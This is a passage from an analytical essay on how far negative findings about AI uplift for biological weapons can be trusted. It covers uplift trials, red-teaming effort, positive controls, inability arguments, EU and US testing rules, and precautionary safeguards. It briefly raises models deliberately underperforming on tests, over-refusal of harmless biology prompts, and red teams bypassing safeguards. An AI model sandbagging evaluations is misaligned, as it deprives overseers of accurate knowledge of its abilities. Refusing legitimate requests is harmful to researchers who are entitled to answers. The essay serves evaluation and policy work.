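The trial can't support that conclusion because everyone in it used an AI model. Without a group that had only the internet, nobody can tell whether either model helped. The comparison with Kimi K3 could support a narrower claim, that Beam adds little to what people can already download. That claim is closer to what Reflection's safety framework measures, since its lowest risk rating, "Limited", means no material change relative to comparable open models.

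The table applies the six items to the trial and to the red teaming that accompanied it.

| Item | What Reflection disclosed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable effect | Individual scores and a warning about the sample size | What effect the company designed the trial to detect |
| Failed attempts | 17 scores of zero | Where the plans went wrong and how often the models refused |
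| Money and hours | Five hours per person, plus 1,500 hours of outside red teaming across 13 kinds of harm | The cost, and how much of the red teaming concerned biology |
| Access | One model per person and no laboratory | Whether Beam's refusals were active, and whether participants had any training in using AI |
| Tests begun | One excluded participant, and laboratory trials in preparation for more capable models | Whether the company registered this trial or ran others like it |
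| Model version | A pre-launch version of Beam | Which version, and how it differed from the release |

Outsiders can estimate the missing statistics. Two Kimi users scored above zero, so at least eight of the ten Beam users would have had to do so for Beam to be significantly better in the usual two-sided test. No Beam user came near 56 points, but because only ten people used Beam, the share of similar novices who could reach that score with it might be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence.

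Reflection AI does not state which model the excluded participant, who did not finish, was using. A flow chart would have shown this. If that person was using Beam and would have scored 56, including them would have raised Beam's average from 0.4 to about 5.5 and almost closed the apparent gap between the models.

The missing information about refusals matters more. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. The two models had similar knowledge of laboratory work with human pathogens, scoring 61% and 60% on questions about it. Beam's users may therefore have scored lower because the model refused to help, although chance could also explain the gap. If refusals were the reason, the result is weak evidence of what people could get from a downloaded copy with the refusals removed.

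The zeros are also hard to interpret. The experts sensibly left several key requirements out of the scoring guide to keep it from being dangerous, but a participant who got only those parts right would have scored zero. An outsider can't tell how many of the zeros arose this way. Reflection also does not state whether the specialist who scored the plans knew which model each person had used.

The company deserves credit for publishing the individual scores, the outlier and the limits of the scoring guide, because leaving them out would have made the report harder to criticize.

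### What can stay secret?

Some details of weapons tests would help the wrong people. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the industry body's members consider safe to share, and with whom:

| Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, main findings and limitations such as low statistical power |
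| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods of uplift trials, detailed analysis and most elicitation techniques |
| Only those responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private test sets |

Most of the six items could be public under this scheme. The smallest detectable effect and the number of tests begun reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. The Forum thinks developers could also publish how many hours they spent improving a model's performance. The main exception is the content of failed attempts. Testers could publish how many approaches they tried and how often the model refused, but not the prompts. AISI describes a similar proposal from Canada's AI safety institute, which favors maximum transparency except for sensitive material such as weapons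 datasets and ways around safeguards.

The tier for some information depends on the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, partly because disclosure should then reveal less that is dangerous. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the details private. This approach is reasonable for a single report, but it assumes that the null result is correct, which is what outsiders are trying to judge. It also means that a very short report could suggest bad news, so a government that expected some bad results would have a reason to keep all its reports short.

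A null result loses the most credibility when the tasks, the scoring guide and the prompts are secret. Outsiders can check the sample size from a public summary, but not whether the graders would have recognized a good plan. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND could reinterpret Active Site's cloning results only because they had the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Under the Forum's scheme, such material might go to a trusted network, but that network would probably not include officials from rival governments, the readers a compliance report most needs to convince.

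McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. This works best when the developer is a company. When a government reports on its own compliance, its own institute is not independent, so the statement would have to come from a neutral country or a panel that both sides had chosen. That country or panel would need to confirm specific facts, such as that the scoring guide gave high marks to plans that experts knew to be good. If it gave only a general assurance that the secret methods were rigorous, the official would just have to trust one more group.

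The government could also publish a hash of the sealed protocol before the trial. If the panel later opened the protocol, it could use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten the tasks or the scoring guide after seeing the results.

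## How much testing effort would be enough?

Testers have done enough when their search would probably have found any uplift that exists for the users and tasks in the claim. Nobody can measure that probability directly for a real weapon, so testers need a rule for when to stop. They could match the resources of the people they worry about, continue until more effort no longer raises scores, wait until several independent teams have failed to find uplift, or offer a reward for finding it.

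### When may testers stop?

A negative finding is a claim about what certain people could do. If testers had everything those people have and still failed, those people would probably fail too. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) similarly requires a red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors at finding ways to cause harm.

Time is the hardest of an attacker's resources for testers to match. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Five testers would work about 800 hours in that time, while five people who spent a year on a project would work about 10,000. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American testing center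 under an earlier name, suggests compensating by giving the red team more access to the model than an attacker would have, or by dividing a hard task into pieces. That might close the gap with a small group, but is unlikely to close it with a state program. Someone also has to decide which kind of attacker to match, and a government that chooses a lone novice sets a low standard for its testing.

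Testers can avoid that choice by continuing until scores stop rising. If doubling the computing time or the hours of practice adds nothing, a richer user should gain little by spending more in the same way. But that user might spend the money on another method, such as fine-tuning, and a flat curve for prompting doesn't show what fine-tuning would add. Scores can also stay at zero until the budget is large enough. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million would have recorded three failures and seen no improvement. Counting the steps completed would probably have revealed the progress.

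Several teams are less likely than one to overlook a technique, and comparing their lists can help estimate how many they all missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 techniques that improve a model's answers on a harmless task, another finds 15, and 10 techniques are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's techniques, so it probably found about half of all the techniques, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. If only two techniques had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 150, of which the teams would have found 33.

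This estimate is usually too low, because a technique that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other. Teams that have read the same papers will also find more of the same techniques than independent teams would. If neither team finds a technique that works, they would have to compare partial successes. A developer or government that chooses the teams can choose weak ones, which is one reason to include a rival's team.

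A prize for demonstrating uplift would give people a motive to find it. The US draft recommends incentives for red teams and bounties for people who report flaws in a model, but it doesn't propose such a prize. One problem is that a prize might attract few serious attempts. Suppose it is $1 million and a biologist puts her chance of winning at 2%. Her expected winnings are $20,000, which might pay for a month or two of work. If she puts her chance at 0.1%, they are only $1,000 and she won't enter. A prize therefore attracts the least effort when experts already think the model is harmless, so an unclaimed prize then adds little evidence that they are right.

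The sponsor could instead pay vetted entrants by the hour, add a bonus for success and publish the total hours worked. The contest would have to use a harmless task, since a public prize for help with weapons would be reckless. An entrant who tried enough tasks would eventually find an apparent gain by chance, so the sponsor should retest a winning result with new participants before paying the bonus.

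A government should probably begin by matching the user, because that choice determines what its null result means. It could then check for a plateau, bring in a second team and pay both teams a bonus for success. But this effort would be wasted if the test could not detect uplift, for example because the graders did not recognize good answers.

### How would a positive control work?

A positive control puts a case with known uplift through the same test. For a human uplift trial, the steps would be:

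1. Choose a harmless proxy task and recruit people like those in the claim.
2. Find a form of help that works on this task, such as an expert tutor or a model that gave clear uplift in an earlier trial.
3. Adjust the help until its effect is about as large as the one the trial has to rule out. A tutor who raises the success rate from 20% to 90% shows only that the trial can detect enormous effects. If the margin is a doubling, the organizers might limit the tutor to an hour a week.
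4. Assign people at random to three groups, which get the internet alone, the internet and the model under test, or the internet and the known help. Keep the graders from knowing who was in which group.
5. Compare the group that had the known help with the internet group. If it did not do clearly better, call the trial inconclusive, whatever happened in the model group.
6. If it did do better, compare the model group with the internet group and check the difference against the agreed margin.

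If 20% of people succeed unaided and help that is known to work doubles that rate, a trial needs about 86 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting its effect. Adding a third group raises the total from 172 people to 258.

That extra effort can make a finding of no uplift much more credible. Suppose an official starts with a 30% estimate that the model gives uplift. The official thinks the trial is equally likely to have 90% power or to be blind, meaning that it indicates uplift 5% of the time whether or not the model gives any. The table treats the two comparisons in the trial as independent.

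| What the official learns | Estimate that the model gives uplift |
|---|---|
| Null result, no positive control | 19% |
| Null result, and the trial detected the known help | 6% |
| Null result, and the trial missed the known help | 28% |

No published uplift trial appears to have included a positive control group. Paskov and colleagues list nine remedies that researchers proposed for problems with these trials, and none is a positive control. The cyber test of Kimi K3 in effect had a positive control, but it measured models working alone.

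The US draft suggests an easier substitute. If laboratory trials had already measured one model's uplift, a developer could compare another model with it on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A much lower score for the second model would suggest less uplift. This is hard to do for now because no trial has clearly established that any model helps with laboratory work, so a human tutor is a better control there. For written tasks, researchers could use one of the models that helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study as the control.

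Passing a positive control shows only that the trial can detect the kind of help the control provides. A trial that detects a tutor's help with manual technique might still miss a model's help with planning. People who know they have a tutor may also try harder, which would make the trial look more sensitive than it is. Paskov and colleagues point out that participants in these trials nearly always know whether they have an AI model, so this knowledge may affect the model group's effort too.

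A tutor also can't reveal whether the AI model is underperforming on purpose. To check whether the testers could detect this, a developer could train a model to hide a harmless ability, then give them the model without saying what the ability was. If they missed it, their failure to find a hidden ability in another model would be much weaker evidence that it had none.

### What if the model fails the easy parts?

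A finding of no uplift is strongest when the model fails badly at simple prerequisites, because such a model is unlikely to help much with the whole project. Similarly, if someone can't do long division, we don't need to give them a calculus exam to know they would fail it.

Researchers developed this reasoning in 2024 as the "inability argument", one kind of safety case. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it. The team then designs proxy tasks that the model could complete if it were capable of any of these, and fine-tunes the model to bring out its full ability. If the model still fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

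*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out in detail for cyberattacks. In one scenario, the model lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of skill. To rule this out, the developer shows that the model does not outperform an apprentice on a set of hacking exercises.

Each step of such an argument depends on an assumption. The list of scenarios has to be complete, the exercises have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to have done their work properly. Goemans and colleagues want developers to state the possible objections to each step, which they call defeaters. A reader who is 90% sure of each of four such steps can be only about 66% sure of the conclusion, if the doubts are independent. Completeness is especially hard to establish. One researcher told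 Paskov and colleagues that a lack of uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the pathways nobody studied. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release for entirely new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can list them beforehand.

A wide margin between the model's score and the experts' makes these doubts less serious. Suppose experts score 60% on a set of basic questions and better elicitation could add 20 points to any model's score. A model that scores 10% would reach only 30%, still far below the experts, while one that scores 55% would pass them. The conclusion about the weaker model would also hold despite some mistakes in choosing the questions.

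This approach works less often now because leading models no longer fail the easy tasks. By January 2025, the US draft had warned that tasks simpler than actual misuse were often of limited use in chemistry and biology, since the best models often matched experts on them. It made an exception for work such as designing new agents. Later that year, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on several biology tests.

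Testers can still find biological tasks that models do badly, such as designing complete cloning experiments or inventing new threats, but most of these are too hard to be prerequisites for misuse. Someone making a known pathogen doesn't need to invent a new one, so a model's failure at invention is little evidence that it can't help with the simpler project. To argue that a model can't help with misuse, testers need tasks that are easier than misuse and that the model still fails. The best models now fail few such tasks.

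*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model lacked dangerous abilities, and that later ones would argue that such abilities would not lead to harm. Developers can still use the first argument for weaker models, including small ones that people can download. A government could use it for those models, but not for the ones that worry its rivals most.

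### What do official rules require?

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official standard for testing effort. CSET explains that the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers that make the most advanced models. The table compares the Code with the US draft, which is also voluntary.

| | EU Code (July 2025) | US draft (January 2025) |
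|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | At least state of the art, and at least as good as the relevant misusers could manage | Maximize performance, and allow for any gap between testers' and attackers' resources |
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Consider testing with and without safeguards |
| Resources | Qualified staff, enough computing for long and repeated runs, usually at least 20 business days | A red team with resources comparable to the attacker's, or an easier task |
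| Outside testers | Required, with two exceptions | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team |
| Human uplift trials | Large enough samples and statistical power are examples of good practice | Samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect |

The EU's elicitation rule combines two of the earlier standards. Developers have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and use the best available techniques, so they can't justify a crude test by assuming that attackers are unskilled. They must minimize the risk that the model underperforms on purpose, and test it with tools like those its users will have. The Code also calls for engineers who can find software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

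The developer still largely chooses which attacker to assume. The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model, describing one class of them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of people who might misuse the model would make negative findings easier to compare.

Outside testers must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It isn't obvious whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. The developer also needs the testers' permission to store or analyze their test questions, which helps keep those questions secret from the people training the next model.

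A developer can do without outside testers if it searches early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It can also do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

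The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out. This makes it harder for a developer to release a series of models that each look only slightly more dangerous than the last. But if the new model and the reference model both score close to 100% on a benchmark, the comparison can't show which is more dangerous.

In practice, developers keep a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers' methods, baselines and reports differ too much to compare easily, and recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with the EU rule. It records flexible token limits in cyber tests and five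 attempts at some CBRN tasks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU is also getting its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced that the Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a group led by the research organization FAR.AI, to develop evaluations of biological threats.

American guidance has moved more slowly on this question. The January 2025 draft does not appear to have been finalized. NIST sought comments until the end of March 2026 on a different draft, about automated question sets (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The White House's voluntary framework from August covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The guidance from the international network of government institutes, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, does not cover how to interpret results.

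These rules and guidelines are mainly for companies and evaluators. They don't settle how hard a government must test its own model before telling another government that it found no weapons uplift.

### What if developers assume there is uplift?

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by applying stricter safeguards whenever it can't rule out uplift. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and model theft. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had done for every earlier model.

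OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August.

Anthropic still took this approach with Mythos 5 in 2026, and made a negative claim only about the higher threshold of replacing world-leading specialists. OpenAI's newer tests also cover more advanced abilities. Turner quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card on a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work without human guidance. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would indicate worrying uplift. The negative findings that developers do make therefore increasingly concern higher thresholds, where testers have even less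 experience of how much effort is enough.

The argument for the precaution is that a catastrophe would do far more harm than the safeguards would. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 100 times as much harm as adding safeguards, protection is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A single null result from the 90% test in the earlier examples would not lower the chance to 1%, so the developer might as well skip the test unless it plans a second, independent one.

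This rule also removes the advantage of a light test. An inconclusive result leads to the same duties as a finding of uplift, so only a thorough test can lift those duties.

Some of the harm falls on legitimate users. In SecureBio's repeated tests, one Anthropic model at first answered only about 37% of harmless biology prompts. Researchers who need such answers may have to apply for special access or use a weaker model. Comparisons between people using a model and people with only the internet may also become rarer, as they have at Anthropic. Once every leading model carries the same warning, readers can no longer use it to tell a slightly helpful model from a very helpful one.

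The precaution also depends on how well the safeguards work. The US draft describes safeguards against misuse as often brittle, and methods for judging them as new. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that developers report how easily people can bypass safeguards, what the model can do once they are bypassed, and how often it wrongly blocks harmless requests. So outsiders would still need to judge a failed search, in this case a red team's failure to bypass the safeguards. Safeguards are at least easier to test than uplift, because one successful bypass shows that they can fail, and the tests don't require a laboratory.

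Safeguards do little for a model that anyone can download and retrain, so a developer that wants to release a capable open-weight model responsibly still needs a negative finding. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss a few weeks after ChatGPT agent, it argued that the model stayed below its "High" capability threshold.

### Could a treaty use the same rule?

If a treaty banned every model for which uplift couldn't be ruled out, it would probably ban all the leading models, and the countries that make them would not sign. A more realistic treaty would presume that any model above an agreed level of ability gives uplift, and would require its owner to guard the weights, restrict dangerous uses and let outsiders test the safeguards. The owner could avoid these duties only with strong evidence, such as a trial that passed a positive control and ruled out uplift as large as the agreed margin.

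Rivals could check the trigger more easily than uplift, because they could use question sets instead of human trials. A government also would not have to admit anything, since the presumption would apply to every model above the trigger. That would remove much of the reason to test lightly. An owner could still train a model to score just below the trigger, so testers would need sealed questions and the right to fine-tune the model.

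Rules for open-weight models would be harder to negotiate. Once a model's weights are public, its owner can't restrict dangerous uses, so the treaty would in effect forbid releasing open models above the line. China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models, would have the most to lose.

Even a treaty that solved these problems would mainly protect against terrorists and other outsiders, because a government can switch off its own safeguards for its weapons scientists.
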